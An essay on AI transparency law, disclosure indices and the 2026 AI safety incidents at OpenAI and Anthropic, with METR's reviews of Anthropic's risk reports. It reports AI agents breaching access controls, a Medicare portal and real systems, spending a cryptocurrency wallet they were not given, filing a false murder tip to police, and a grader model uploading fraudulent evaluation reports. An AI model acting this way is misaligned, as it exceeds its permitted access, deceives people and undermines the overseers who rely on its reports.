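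Legislators in both states reduced the penalties before the laws took effect. California's maximum was once $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and New York's were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties in California. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million for a failure that might cost it $1 million in California.

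The state laws also keep much of the most useful information from the public. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must begin publishing anonymised yearly reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These yearly reports may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers could not use them to choose a safer company.

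New York's law probably creates a stronger forum than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules. In California, one office receives the reports, and only the attorney general's office can seek penalties.

### How much companies publish

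The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies that scored badly. But they also found that companies had become less open, particularly about training data, computing power and how people use their models. IBM has published nearly everything on the list and stayed in business, though it does not build the most capable models and may have less to lose from rivals reading its documents.

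The index measures whether a company has published information, not whether the information is true or anyone has acted on it. A developer could raise its score without becoming more accountable, much as the UK government ranked highly for openness while giving the wrong reason for its public-private partnerships.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI afterwards set up a public page for cases of its models misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to report safety problems. By 16 October the page listed 19 incidents, most from May or June.

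*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in the agent's written reasoning, but it carried on. An automated grader marked some of its answers correct, so training could have rewarded the behaviour. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

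The cryptocurrency payment happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September, at least 67 days later. This is awkward for the new laws, because their deadlines start when the company finds out. If OpenAI had found the payment on 1 September and had been obliged to report it, the two state deadlines would have worked out like this:

67 days to discover + 15 days to report = 82 days (California)

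67 days to discover + 3 days to report = 70 days (New York)

New York's much stricter deadline would have saved 12 days. Better monitoring could have saved more than two months.

One entry looks more encouraging. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and the case was on the page within ten days. But any October incident that OpenAI takes three months to notice would not have appeared by then, so it is too early to conclude that detection has improved.

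### Who heard about the Medicare breach, and when?

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". As the headline suggests, the government was by then considering tougher rules.

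SB 53 probably would not have brought the news any sooner. California's legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. For example, a developer has to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must report to Californian officials but does not have to tell the organisation whose computers the model entered. OpenAI's list was late, but it probably went well beyond what the law required.

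Anthropic's disclosures followed a similar pattern. On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, the company announced that several models, including one called Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

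Twelve days before that announcement, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a different kind of test. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which contained a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of anyone. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

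The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it to investigators. Anthropic published the case on 9 October, 83 days after it happened, along with others in which Claude exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

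A search of cybersecurity tests would not have turned up a murder tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes running automated monitors over other internal evaluations, but these were of models the company had not yet released, and Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025. A company can search thoroughly and report the results honestly, yet still give readers too good an impression if it searched in the wrong place.

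OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour. Anthropic says it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Most of the disclosures in earlier sections produced weaker results. But publicity may not have caused these changes, since the companies found the problems before publishing them and might have fixed them anyway.

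Anthropic also published the full record of one of its July cases. Its researchers had edited the record to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, and the model still attacked them. Anthropic considers the incidents limited because the models stuck to their assigned exercises and never hid what they did. Other researchers can use the record to check at least part of that judgement, which they could not do with a summary.

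### What METR saw

Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's safety claims in more depth. The company regularly publishes a risk report, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of it several times, with access to material the public cannot see.

In one part of the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on other evidence, including its own tests.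 Someone who read only the report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and few readers could have found the counting error.

The next report, in August, covered misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do much worse. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

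Why the risk was low matters more than the agreement that it was low. If safeguards kept it low, they might do the same for the next model, but if it was low because the models had limited abilities, the agreement becomes less reassuring each time Anthropic releases a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples that the company left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version resembles the bail model's explanation, which left out race and gender. Its statements may all have been true, but readers would still have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

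### Public reports and confidential access

On this evidence, reviewers with confidential access found things that public reports did not reveal, but the access came with conditions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during the company's checks, but publication still depended on Anthropic's permission.

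Anthropic has since loosened those terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. The company has no veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider who hadn't seen the company's internal data could not have raised that doubt with much authority.

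METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out alongside it, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

So the public saw less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions when METR had better access. This makes sense, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. Anthropic's reason is also serious, since helping rivals speed up could increase the risk METR was assessing. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than the unexplained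 gap New York employers leave when they post no hiring audit.

Readers still have to trust METR, which cannot make Anthropic do anything. In Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge, but someone else has to impose any consequences. Its access also depends on Anthropic's consent. A company with more to hide could decline, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not give any particular assessor a right of access.

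### Demands that a company cannot refuse

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to hand over information without its consent. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent demands for testimony to people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

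The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that it monitored its agents closely and its documents show that it did not, the agency has an obvious case. It is less clear how consumer law would deal with a company that accurately described a dangerous practice. Even so, Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

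The White House has taken a more cooperative approach. On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This could spread outside examination to companies that have so far avoided it. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors will be in place before there are minimum standards to audit against. New York's hiring audits, some of which used pooled or random data, are a reason for caution. The new audits' effect will depend largely on whether the auditors can publish a bad result and whether anyone in government has to respond to it.

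### Does publishing incidents punish candour?

A company that publishes its failures gives journalists, regulators and rivals material to use against it. The 19 incidents OpenAI published led to headlines about rogue agents, while a developer that published none avoided such headlines without necessarily being safer. American hospitals faced the same problem with medical errors.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for revealing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet. These included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put pressure on models' written reasoning. If critics treat each admission only as proof of bad faith, the company's lawyers can easily argue for a shorter report next year.

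Disclosure without any risk of consequences is closer to publicity than to accountability. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had told them late, and the Australian prime minister objected after the government had waited about three months to hear of a breach of its own portal. Eventually publishing the details of an incident does not excuse a developer, just as it would not excuse a chemical company for a leak.

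The second argument is stronger when a mistake affects outsiders, because they need to know quickly even if disclosure hurts the company. The first is stronger for internal near misses, which other developers could learn from and which a company could easily keep to itself. Regulators can take account of both by treating a company that reports a mistake promptly more leniently than one that hides it or never looks for it. SB 53 does a little of this, since it keeps incident reports confidential and does not penalise misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. According to ZwillGen, it also protects employees who report serious dangers. This makes it riskier for a company to stay silent.

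Compulsory reporting would help candid developers more if it covered more kinds of incident, because their rivals would then have to publish those incidents too. But incident counts would still be hard to interpret. Suppose two developers each report 19 incidents, but one monitors all of its agents' activity and the other monitors a tenth. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored activity, the second developer has had about 190 and detected 19. Unless both must also disclose how much they monitor, the first gets no credit for monitoring more.
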